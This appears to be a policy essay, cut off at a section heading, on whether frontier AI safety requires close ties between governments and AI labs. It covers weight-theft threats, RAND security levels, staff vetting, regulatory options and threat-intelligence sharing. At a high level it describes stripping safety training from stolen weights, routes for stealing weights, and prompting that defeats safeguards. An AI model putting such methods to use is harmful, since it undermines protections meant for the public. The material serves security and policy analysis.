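# Does Effective Frontier AI Safety Require Close Integration Between the State and AI Labs?

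## What the claim says and what counts as close integration

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are private firms, and for most of their history governments treated them much like other software companies. That has changed as their models have become good at breaking into computer networks, and people now disagree about how closely the state and the labs should be tied. One side holds that the most capable models can't be made safe unless governments and labs work closely together. The other replies that a government so entangled with the labs can no longer oversee them. Here, state–lab integration means lasting ties between the two through information, technical help, inspection, purchasing, shared staff or ownership.

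Much of the dispute is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or the monitoring it applies to its customers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the computing), while a cluster of only a few can run it once trained. The weights of the top openly downloadable models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief therefore avoids nearly all the cost of development. The loss is also hard to reverse, because nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

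A state can play five roles towards a lab. A protector guards the lab against spies and saboteurs, and an informant tells the lab what the state's intelligence services know about those threats. A regulator sets rules and punishes breaches. A customer buys the lab's products. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An owner holds some or all of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. One government can hold several of these roles at once, but they can conflict, because a protector needs the lab's trust and a regulator has to be prepared to lose it.

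### The precondition argument

People who think that integration is a precondition of safety seldom set the argument out formally. Pieced together from the security literature, it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Frontier AI is safe only if somebody protects the weights from theft, the lab knows what threats it currently faces, and somebody can enforce rules on the lab.

Premise 2 is that each of these needs something only the state has, such as secret intelligence or the force of law, or something only the lab has, such as the models and test results.

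Premise 3: State and lab can exchange these things only through close and lasting ties.

Conclusion: Frontier AI safety requires close state–lab integration.

Premise 1 is plausible but leaves out a lot. A lab with well-guarded weights, excellent intelligence and a strict regulator may still train a model that deceives its users, because nobody involved knows how to prevent it. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that integration is one condition of safety among others.

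The fullest current defence of Premise 2 comes from Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda that draws on interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. They argue that defending against the best-funded state attackers requires physically isolated computing at secure sites and counterintelligence work against infiltrators, and that no company can supply either at scale. They add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society, so a lab that answers to investors will stop adding layers too early. Governments also depend on labs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the models that labs use internally, points out that a government may have to tailor its protection to what those models can do. To do that, it needs visibility into the models, which the lab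 provides in exchange for protection.

Some of the people who make this case stand to gain from it. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments; they disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The labs also have interests at stake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Washington for classified threat intelligence, and that OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership while complaining of burdensome rules from individual US states. This doesn't refute Premise 2, but a lab that asks for classified intelligence and lighter rules wants the state to protect it without regulating it, and Premise 1 requires the state to do both.

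The argument depends most on Premise 3, which is also the least defended. There is a reason to want *lasting* ties, since Gekker and colleagues put the strongest protection at least five years away and note that other US public-private partnerships often run for more than twenty. The case for *close* ties is less complete. A law can make a lab hand over test results even if the lab dislikes its regulator, just as tax authorities obtain accounts from companies that would rather keep them private. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that US security agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies. Some of the exchange that Premise 2 requires may depend on trust built over years, but some may need only a law or a point of contact.

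According to the rival argument, the fusion critique, integration defeats the oversight meant to justify it because it gives the state a stake in the lab's success. On this view, that stake destroys adversarial distance, which is the separation of interests, staff, money and legal power that keeps an overseer willing and able to act against the lab it oversees.

### Four readings of "precondition"

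The word "precondition" hides several choices, and evidence for one version of the claim may do nothing for another.

Strictly, a precondition is something without which safety fails. A single alternative route to the same protection would therefore refute the claim, though integration might still be useful. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a 2026 study by the US research organisation RAND, identifies actions by businesses and civil society that in some cases compensate for gaps in what government does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that governments are badly placed to do most of the auditing of labs, because the work demands speed, specialist skill and sustained access to private data. It favours a largely private system of independent verifiers, bodies outside both the lab and the government that check whether a lab meets a standard. It also holds that such a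 system would be inadequate without public standards and oversight. This supports a public role, but not necessarily close integration. Neither work offers a substitute for counterintelligence, which no auditor can perform.

Whether the claim holds also depends on which safety functions it covers. A lab can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without help from an intelligence service, but it very probably needs that help to catch an engineer whom a foreign service has recruited. Enforcement falls in between, depending on how much certainty a government wants. Barnett argues that a state that wants high assurance about how companies train their models must be able to monitor training within its borders. A regime based on legal liability, or on companies' reports of their own test results, can manage with less monitoring.

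Whether a lab needs close integration also depends on timing. RAND's security levels grade the protection of model weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. On these figures, a lab can make much of the progress alone and needs integration only when its models are valuable enough for one of those states to make stealing them a top priority. But because SL5 takes so long to reach, a lab that will need it at the end of 2031 has to start building now, with the state's help, before anyone can be sure that the need will arise.

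The last choice concerns the government itself. If safety includes protection from misuse by the state, close integration with an unaccountable government reduces it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI rules says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and also calls for independent oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers a partnership between US companies and a group of allied states to a project run by Washington alone, partly because several governments would have to debate and agree on what the partnership does. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that private companies may be unable to manage the safety of very powerful AI, but warns that a careless state project could damage national security more than the status quo.

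The strongest combination of these readings is that every safety function requires integration today, with whatever government is in power. None of the works above defends that claim. The weakest, that some ties help with some things, hardly needs defending. Gekker and colleagues support a claim between the two, that state help is necessary for one function, protecting weights, at the top of the scale. Whether it is also necessary for learning about threats and for enforcing rules are separate questions.

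### Kinds of tie and kinds of distance

"Close" describes the relationship between states and labs poorly because they can be tied in many ways. Gekker and colleagues use "public-private partnership" to cover secure data centres, mock attacks by government hackers, research funding, binding security standards and subsidies, although paying a lab is very different from disciplining it. It helps to separate these ties and ask what each one puts at risk.

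| Tie | What it involves | Distance most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Threat warnings to the lab, incident reports to the state | Little, unless secrecy keeps the overseer from acting in public |
| Technical help | State experts test the lab's defences and advise on repairs | Interests, since the state may later judge its own advice |
| Inspection | Officials examine models, records and premises | Legal power, where the lab can end the visit |
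| Purchasing | Agencies buy models or pay for security | Money and interests |
| Shared staff or facilities | Secondments, training runs at government sites | Staff |
| Ownership or command | Shares, board seats, binding orders | All four |

Distance of interests means that the overseer does not gain when the lab does well. It can disappear even if no money or staff move between them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that under the logic of an arms race, any restraint on the companies comes to look like an obstacle to national security. Distance of staff means that the people who judge the lab are not its recent or future colleagues. Distance of money means that neither side's budget depends on the other. When these distances are lost, the usual result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the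 public. The OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence*, guidance on shielding regulators from undue influence, covers similar ground in five dimensions, which Armiento (2019) lists as clear roles, transparency, finance, leadership and staff behaviour.

That list has no separate heading for legal power, which matters a great deal for AI. Inspectors can have access by right, which the law compels, or access by consent, which the lab can withdraw. Access by consent leaves even an honest inspector in a weak position, because offending the lab could end the access. Present US arrangements rest mostly on consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Executive Order 14409 opens a voluntary channel for early government access to "covered frontier models", which are those whose cyber capabilities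 pass a classified threshold.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to be close to the companies it licenses when gathering information but distant when it comes to technical help. Its statement of principles, *Values*, includes the line that "independence does not imply isolation", meaning that the regulator must seek facts and opinions from those companies and then decide on its own assessment. The NRC also insists that it is not a consulting organisation, so applicants have to bring their own designs and methods. Brett Klukan, a lawyer at the commission, distinguishes two dictionary senses of independence, freedom from control by others and freedom from reliance on others. An AI overseer could have the first without the second if it took orders from nobody but depended on the lab to explain how a model works.

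In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) offers a theory of how the combination might work. He compared the roles that the governments of Brazil, India and South Korea played in building their computer industries, and argued that the useful question is what kind of involvement the state has, since it is always involved to some degree. *The Always Embedded State* (2018) summarises what Evans found in the successful East Asian cases. Dense ties connected ministries with leading industrialists, and a professional civil service gave the state a coherent policy of its own and kept officials from preying on the economy. This is encouraging because it shows that close ties and a disciplined bureaucracy can coexist. But Evans studied states that wanted their firms to grow, and an overseer of AI must sometimes want a firm to stop. It remains unclear whether such a bureaucracy would halt a project that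 the country's leaders badly wanted.

### Soft nationalization

Ties between the state and a lab also accumulate. In 2024, people in the AI debate began using the term "soft nationalization" for state control that grows one measure at a time while the company stays in private hands. A government might first require reports on large training runs, then place a permanent liaison in the lab, then demand security clearances for senior researchers, and later claim a say over customers, board seats or model releases. People use the term to describe what the US government seems likely to do under pressure from national security concerns, not to recommend it.

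The boundary between close integration and regulation is blurred, and the label is easy to overuse. Banks and drug companies face heavy reporting requirements and inspection, but few people would call them nationalized. The useful distinction is between the state setting general rules within which companies make their own decisions and the state making particular decisions for a particular company. Seizure differs from both because it transfers ownership. The Cairo Review argues that what matters is custody of the models, control over access and the authority to release them, rather than ownership. It expects US control to advance in stages, from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration, with outright takeover reserved for a crisis. In 2026 the US government brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 without taking over the company.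 ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* calls the broader pattern capture in reverse, in which the state captures firms whose technology it considers critical.

Writers use terms like "nationalization" differently, so it helps to check what each one means. R Street applies "soft" nationalization to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which may bring the state a lot of money but little say over safety. State ownership of AI also need not involve the labs. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) concentrates on the government's own AI capacity, alongside utility-style rules for private companies.

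### One week at an invented lab

Suppose a lab is about to release a new model. On Monday its security staff notice that an engineer's account has been used at night, from an unfamiliar machine, to copy files on servers next to those that hold the model's weights. On Thursday its testers find that the model can take over the control software of a water treatment plant, and that an hour of persistent prompting can defeat its safeguards. Each discovery affects how serious the other is. If the intruder has the weights, postponing the release will not keep the model from hostile actors, and the water companies need a warning at once.

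The first case is a state at arm's length, which requires labs by law to report serious incidents and dangerous test results but has no other ties to them. On Monday the lab calls the police and hires a security firm, which recognises some of the intruder's tools but cannot tell whether the intruder is a criminal gang or a foreign service. An intelligence agency may have seen the same tools in another company's network, but it has no cleared contact at the lab and may not know that the lab needs the information. The lab disconnects the servers and hopes that this is enough. The regulator learns of Thursday's result some days later, from the lab's own account. It is independent of the lab and can forbid the release if the statute gives it that power. Without the reporting law, only the lab's managers would know about the result, and they have a reason to launch on schedule.

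Under partial integration, the intelligence agency has a standing channel to two cleared employees, and by Monday evening it has told them whose tools the intruder used and where that intruder usually hides a second way in. A separate authority has an embedded examiner, a government inspector who is stationed at the lab and can watch its work as it happens. The examiner sees Thursday's test result when the testers do, and the examiner's office can order a delay. Who may shut down the servers depends on what the parties agreed beforehand; Gekker and colleagues stress that incident response relies on clearly defined authority for such disruptive steps. The arrangement works as long as the agency helping with the intrusion has no influence over the office judging the release. If one agency does both jobs and the lab can withdraw its access, the official who needs the lab's records to chase the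 spy has a reason to be lenient about the release. The agency may also want the model for itself, since the model's ability to take over water plants could be used against other countries.

Under state ownership, a single chain of command leads to the responsible minister, who knows about both discoveries by Thursday night and can disconnect the servers, cancel the release and warn the water companies without asking anyone's permission. Neither of the other arrangements allows such a fast response. But the minister has also promised the cabinet a working model by the autumn and will have to answer for the break-in. Both discoveries are probably secret by now, so a court, a parliamentary committee or an independent verifier will hear of them only if the minister decides to tell them. If the minister instead concludes that the safeguards are good enough after all, nobody with the power to object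 will know about the discoveries.

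## Protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services

A lab protects the public from its models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering prompts and responses, closing the accounts of people who misuse them, and withdrawing a model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Only the training carries over to a stolen copy, because the other safeguards work only while the model runs on computers the lab controls.

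A model's safety training is stored in its weights, but a thief can remove it. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, described how Palisade removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Meta had released that model for download. Llama 2 was not very capable, but stronger models have the same weakness, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further for any purpose.

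Theft would also defeat safety plans that depend on a careful developer. Some labs hope to closely supervise models they don't fully trust and use them for safety research. Ladish expects that anyone under enough pressure to steal such a model would skip the supervision and race ahead. This is a guess about motives, but a reasonable one, since a thief trying to catch up has little reason to slow down.

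### RAND's attackers and security levels

The argument that labs need the state to protect weights goes back largely to *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND (2024) after interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, AI companies and the security industry. They began with the attackers, whom they divided into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), each with all the abilities of the one below:

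- OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- OC2: professionals who put moderate effort into whatever target looks easy.
- OC3: large criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- OC4: the standard operations of leading intelligence services, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
- OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

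RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes by which attackers could steal weights and groups them into nine kinds. Four are ordinary computer crime: running hostile code, stealing passwords, breaking access controls and finding a less protected copy. One is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. The others are eavesdropping on isolated equipment, entering the building, tampering with suppliers, and bribing, threatening or planting staff. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each category of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. They judged eight routes infeasible for the three least capable categories (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for intelligence services, so a security team that has only faced criminals may not have prepared for them.

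Each security level is the protection needed against attackers with the same number, so SL4 should stop OC4. The scale normally introduces a control at the lowest level whose attackers could use the route it blocks. A lab needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 also requires the lab to build limits into hardware at critical points instead of trusting ordinary software. At SL5, RAND asks for a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone and protection equal to that of Top Secret intelligence. Even then, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

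RAND concluded that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Later advocates of integration rely heavily on this sentence, but the report offers little argument for it, because Nevo and colleagues considered only what labs could do. The sentence is a hedged expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about this end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The case for state help depends on the truth lying somewhere between these views, since the first implies that labs can protect their weights without the state and the second implies that the state's help won't be enough. Outsiders can't easily check where the truth lies, because most of the relevant operations never become public.

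### Progress since 2024

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still thought SL3 was about a year's work away, which suggests that progress had been slow or the earlier guess was too optimistic.

The labs' own statements are hard to place on this scale. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a later RAND study, compared the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found that they draw on different standards. Labs also differ in the thresholds at which they promise to add protection. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated "AI Safety Level 3" protections, but this level doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3, because AI safety levels are based on what a model can do and RAND's levels on the attacker that the lab wants to stop.

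The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force. The task force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, includes about 100 engineers and specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It plans against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that a lab has to begin years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips.

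Under the draft, a lab keeps the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. The link out of each enclave is deliberately too slow to carry the weights away, even if every other defence fails. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take about three months. The rooms follow US rules for places that hold secret intelligence, with no windows and shielding against stray electromagnetic signals. Two people with the lab's highest access level must be present at all times, and only code that the lab has tested and signed can run next to the weights.

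These measures are expensive, and they also limit how a lab can train its models. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Today's commercial AI chips also lack some of the protections that the draft requires, and manufacturers need years to design them in, so for this part of SL5 the lab depends more on its chip supplier than on its government.

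An isolated network also can't serve millions of customers over the internet. RAND noted in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to run a public product at SL5, and the task force's network is meant for training and internal use. The task force mainly considers a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, when its unreleased model may be worth more than the one it sells. So the claim that labs need the state for SL5 applies, for now, to unreleased models.

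The know-how behind the models is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to this know-how and identifies 44 routes of attack. A lab can lock weights in a few rooms, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A lab that secures only its weights may therefore still lose its know-how, and protecting know-how depends even more on trustworthy staff than protecting weights does.

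The task force's target for SL5 is at least two years earlier than the estimate by Gekker and colleagues, who allow at least five years. The sources agree more on whether the state may have to help, but they come from a small, overlapping group. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the 2024 RAND report and the 2026 agenda, and the task force's draft thanks three people who co-wrote the agenda for contributing. Their agreement therefore isn't independent confirmation, though they may well be right, and few other people know the subject as closely.

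### Which controls need the state

The table below combines RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 with the task force's draft and the kinds of government help that Mitch and colleagues describe. None of these sources sorts the controls by who could supply them, so that sorting is a judgement and some entries are debatable.

| Area | What a lab can build or buy | What the state can supply at a distance | What seems to need lasting state involvement |
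|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and networks | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data. SL5: a network with no outside connection | Encryption standards and approved equipment lists | Little |
| Chips | SL4: chips that keep weights protected while in use. SL5: mathematically checked key components | Technical standards, research funding | Little |
| Buildings | SL4: guards, access logs, device bans. SL5: shielded rooms, supervised entry for everyone | Construction rules for secret facilities | Use of classified government sites, defence against armed attack |
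| Staff | SL4: insider-threat team, integrity tests. SL5: access tiers, two-person rules, private background checks | Pass-or-fail checks against security databases | Continuous vetting, counterintelligence |
| Suppliers | SL4: audits of hardware and software. SL5: in-house or exceptionally reliable suppliers only | Supply-chain standards, public warnings about suppliers | Secret intelligence about tampering or hidden foreign control |
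| Testing | SL4: testers who know how intelligence agencies work. SL5: a constant search for undiscovered flaws | Government testers who visit and report | Repeated tests based on current secret intelligence |

The lab does most of the work at both levels. Even for the secure rooms, Thiergart and colleagues use the government's building rules but let the lab's chief security officer certify the result, and they replace government clearances with the lab's access tiers. For SL4, a lab can hire former intelligence officers to test its defences.

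The state can also do a lot to protect model weights without a permanent presence in labs, for example by testing their defenses. Testers from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, whereas commercial tests tend to last two or three months. Some government testers can also imitate foreign intelligence services more closely because they have read secret reports about them. Mitch and colleagues recommend offering government testing to labs. But military testing teams struggle to keep staff, and CISA lost testers in the government cuts of early 2025, so labs can't count on this help.

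Controls on personnel are the hardest to obtain without the state. A private investigator can check a candidate's career and talk to referees, but cannot see intelligence services' files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list the need for government involvement as an open question. They mention classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers as possible ways to secure that involvement. These would create very different relationships between the state and the lab. For example, a classified contract makes the state a customer of the lab, which a statute need not do.

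Vetting also doesn't require close integration between the state and labs. The US government checks port workers for criminal records and links to terrorism, and it used to screen chemical workers against a terrorism watchlist, which identified at least ten people with suspected links. Those arrangements lasted for years without making ports or chemical plants part of the state. Mitch and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which a lab submits the names of applicants for sensitive roles and gets back a pass or a fail for each. But such a check finds only people whom the government already has reason to suspect. It will miss an engineer whom a foreign service recruited last month, or one who might be recruited because they need money.

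To catch that engineer, the lab has to tell counterintelligence officers about odd behaviour, and the officers have to tell the lab enough to act on. They need to do this repeatedly, about named people and before anyone has proof. That probably requires officials who know the lab well and a few employees whom those officials trust. Sharing a secret warning that somebody has tampered with a particular shipment of chips probably requires much the same.

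Some measures that only a state can take do not require integration with the labs. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put a national deterrence strategy among their top priorities. Under such a strategy, the government would decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights, for example with sanctions, and tell other states enough about its plans to deter them. No US office is currently responsible for preparing one. A government could adopt this strategy without placing officials in the labs, although it would need to hear about thefts.

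The premise that security requires integration holds for only some of these security measures. It is well supported for counterintelligence, and plausible for continuous vetting and secret warnings about suppliers. For isolated networks, better chips and secure rooms, the lab needs money, time and good suppliers, and the state can help through standards and occasional testing. Deep integration across all areas of security would need further justification.

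### RAND's four governance options

Even if a lab can protect itself, someone may have to require it to. Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed 17 people, and outlined four ways to improve security at the labs.

| Option | Who sets and checks the requirements | Level it aims at | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
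| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, empowered by Congress | Roughly SL3 as a baseline, up to SL4 for the riskiest models | Fines, or a halt to training or release |
| Authorisation for federal use | A federal procurement office, with accredited private assessors | Up to SL5, depending on how sensitive the government's data are | Loss of authorisation to serve federal agencies |
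| Industry certification | A consortium of labs and experts, with private auditors and non-voting officials | Whatever the members agree | Public loss of the certificate |
| Self-regulation with state help | Each lab | Whatever each lab chooses | None |

The first option gives the state by far the most control. A lab would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and admit inspectors. In the illustrative scheme, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continues, up to a total cap tied to annual revenue. The strictest tier covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Authorisation for federal use gives the state power only over labs that want its business, and the regulator would be part of the same government that buys from them. Under industry certification, officials could attend meetings but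 not vote. Mitch and colleagues doubt that this could enforce much, since comparable industry-run schemes in electricity and payment cards still rely on powers the government grants.

However, a lab can work closely with the state without being under its control. A regulator can inspect and fine a lab while having little else to do with it, but under self-regulation with state help, the lab would receive classified intelligence, let government hackers into its network and have officials investigate its staff. The option with the least state control therefore includes most of the ties that SL5 seems to need. Mitch and colleagues nevertheless rate it lowest for security, because labs could decline the help and many would keep their weaker defences.

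A government could combine the two by setting binding standards for all the leading labs and offering expert help to those that ask. But labs may refuse the help if they think it will lead to penalties. Mitch and colleagues report that labs may hesitate to admit government testers partly because any weakness the testers find could bring more scrutiny. They propose starting with joint exercises in which the lab's defenders watch the testers at work, after both sides have agreed how to share the findings. This might make testing more acceptable to labs, but if the agreement keeps the findings from the regulator, the regulator will not learn about the weaknesses it should be correcting.

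### Why labs spend too little

The economic case for state involvement starts with the fact that society gets most of the benefit of strong security. Protecting weights is therefore partly a public good that benefits everyone, including the lab's competitors, whether or not they pay for it.

A lab may decline a security measure that would benefit the country as a whole, because the lab bears only part of the losses from a theft. With invented figures, take a measure that costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of theft by ten percentage points, and a theft that would cost the lab $5 billion and the rest of the country $50 billion. The measure would save the lab an expected $0.5 billion, which is less than it costs, so the lab declines. It would have saved the country as a whole, including the lab, an expected $5.5 billion, which is more than it costs.

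Labs have their own reasons to protect their model weights, which are the most valuable thing they own. Ladish thinks these reasons might take labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5, which he roughly estimates could take up a third of a lab's budget. Competition also discourages this spending, because a lab that spends this much falls behind rivals that don't. And if several labs have similar models, a thief can target the one with the weakest defences, so much of what a more careful lab has spent is wasted from the country's point of view.

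This is a strong argument for government action but a weaker one for integration. A government can correct the incentive by requiring security, fining labs that neglect it or making them liable for the consequences of a theft. It can also pay, as Gekker and colleagues suggest, through shared funding, shared facilities or guaranteed purchases. Unlike a legal requirement, these arrangements tie the finances of state and lab together. The choice depends partly on who should bear the cost and partly on whether investors would fund eight layers of security only because the law required it.

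### Objections to putting the state in charge of security

Governments lose secrets too. RAND mentions severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies. Ladish describes how Chinese attackers stole 22 million federal personnel records and obtained plans of the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way to others. These cases show that state involvement doesn't guarantee security, but not that a lab would do better alone, since most companies don't face the most capable attackers as constantly as intelligence agencies do. The F-35 theft even supports closer checks on suppliers.

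Vetting staff to protect model weights creates a new target for foreign intelligence services, whether the lab or the government keeps the files. The stolen personnel records came from the system that handles security clearances, for which applicants have to disclose debts, relationships and foreign contacts. This information is useful to foreign recruiters. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to collect a private version of the same form from their staff. Pass-or-fail checks reduce the danger because they need fewer intimate details, but they also reveal less about a candidate.

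Strict security can also keep out people who make AI safer. Full government clearances require US citizenship, and AI research depends heavily on foreign-born staff. Outside researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights. The task force's draft requires that work to be done inside an enclave, where anyone without the lab's highest access level needs a constant escort. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

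Technical controls can preserve some outside access to models. RAND recommends interfaces that let people work with a model without being able to copy it, and the task force's draft keeps most experiments outside the enclaves. This is enough for researchers who only need to query a model, but those who need to examine its internals will still need permission from whoever controls entry to the enclaves. If that is the lab or the agency that protects it, security may become an excuse to keep out critics. The rules could reserve some places in the enclaves for independent verifiers, whom the security service would vet for espionage risks but not for their opinions. Smaller companies are also at a disadvantage, because large ones can more easily afford to comply.

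The remaining objection is that guarding the weights gives the state some control over them. RAND warns that a lab will find its weights much harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. In most of its analysis, RAND assumes that the thief is foreign. A government that owns the building, employs the guards and holds the encryption keys could take the model within hours, which would bring it close to running a single national project.

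The SL5 proposals offer some protection against the government itself taking the weights, although they were designed to stop other thieves. RAND's benchmark forbids spare keys and alternative means of access, so a government backdoor would breach the standard. The task force's draft requires two people for critical operations on the weights and leaves the lab to certify the rooms. Under these rules, a state could provide vetting and counterintelligence without having custody of a model.

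Vetting still gives the state considerable power. If only cleared employees can enter the enclave, an agency can halt a lab's work by withdrawing a few clearances, and it may refuse to give reasons because the evidence is secret. A right of appeal to a judge who can read that evidence would make it harder for the agency to pressure a lab this way. But appeals would be slow, and a lab that has lost its key staff in the middle of a training run may give in before the judge decides.

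## Sharing threat intelligence and classified knowledge

Besides protecting its weights, a lab needs to know who is trying to attack it and which of its models' answers would help someone build a weapon. Governments hold much of this knowledge and keep a good deal of it secret. Intelligence agencies track foreign hacking groups, and weapons scientists know which details a would-be bomb-maker is likely to lack. The lab has logs of what people ask its models, and its staff know better than any official how the models behave and where their safeguards fail. A lab employee may therefore overlook a question about metalworking whose significance would be clear to a government scientist, who never sees it.

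For the precondition argument to hold here, narrow agreements must be unable to carry this knowledge, and there is now some evidence on that.

### Warnings and industry sharing bodies

The simplest way to share threat intelligence is for an agency to warn the companies at risk, but agencies can't always do this because a detailed warning may expose an informant or a tapped line. CSET notes that they can still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, says that the cybersecurity agency CISA now sends fewer alerts because it has less money and fewer staff. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that CISA was involved in the task force that President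 Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators.

Companies can also warn each other. In many industries they do this through an information sharing and analysis centre, which pools members' reports of attacks and gives agencies a single point of contact. A bipartisan Senate working group has suggested one for AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already handles some sharing of threat intelligence between labs. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models or safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients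 may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a lab that learns of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) may use it to test and repair its own models, but not for commercial ends.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. This is the forum's own account, and it gives no figures or examples of attacks that sharing stopped. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether anyone enforces it. Governments have no part in it so far, and in May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with them.

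### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 created a channel for sharing information about flaws in ordinary software, which frontier models often find faster than programmers can fix them. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026.

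A company that uses an AI model to find a software flaw can report it to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and helps check and rank the reports. Analysts then take serious flaws to whoever maintains the affected program, and the clearinghouse helps distribute the repair. Officials also plan to look for flaws themselves using closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't require anyone to fix a flaw.

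The state may help most by ranking security flaws by priority. An agency that knows a foreign service is exploiting a particular flaw can move it to the top of the list without explaining why, so companies would benefit from secret intelligence without seeing it.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that security experts were sceptical a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, the security chief at a company that secures AI-written code, saw no need for the clearinghouse, because private firms were doing the job well and Congress had already told CISA to raise awareness of flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thought that a clearinghouse could be valuable but that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. She also questioned the choice of the Treasury,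 since researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and have working relationships with CISA. Some of the critics have a stake in the private alternatives, but the point about trust is hard to dismiss, because a voluntary clearinghouse receives only what people choose to send it.

### The law that protects companies that share

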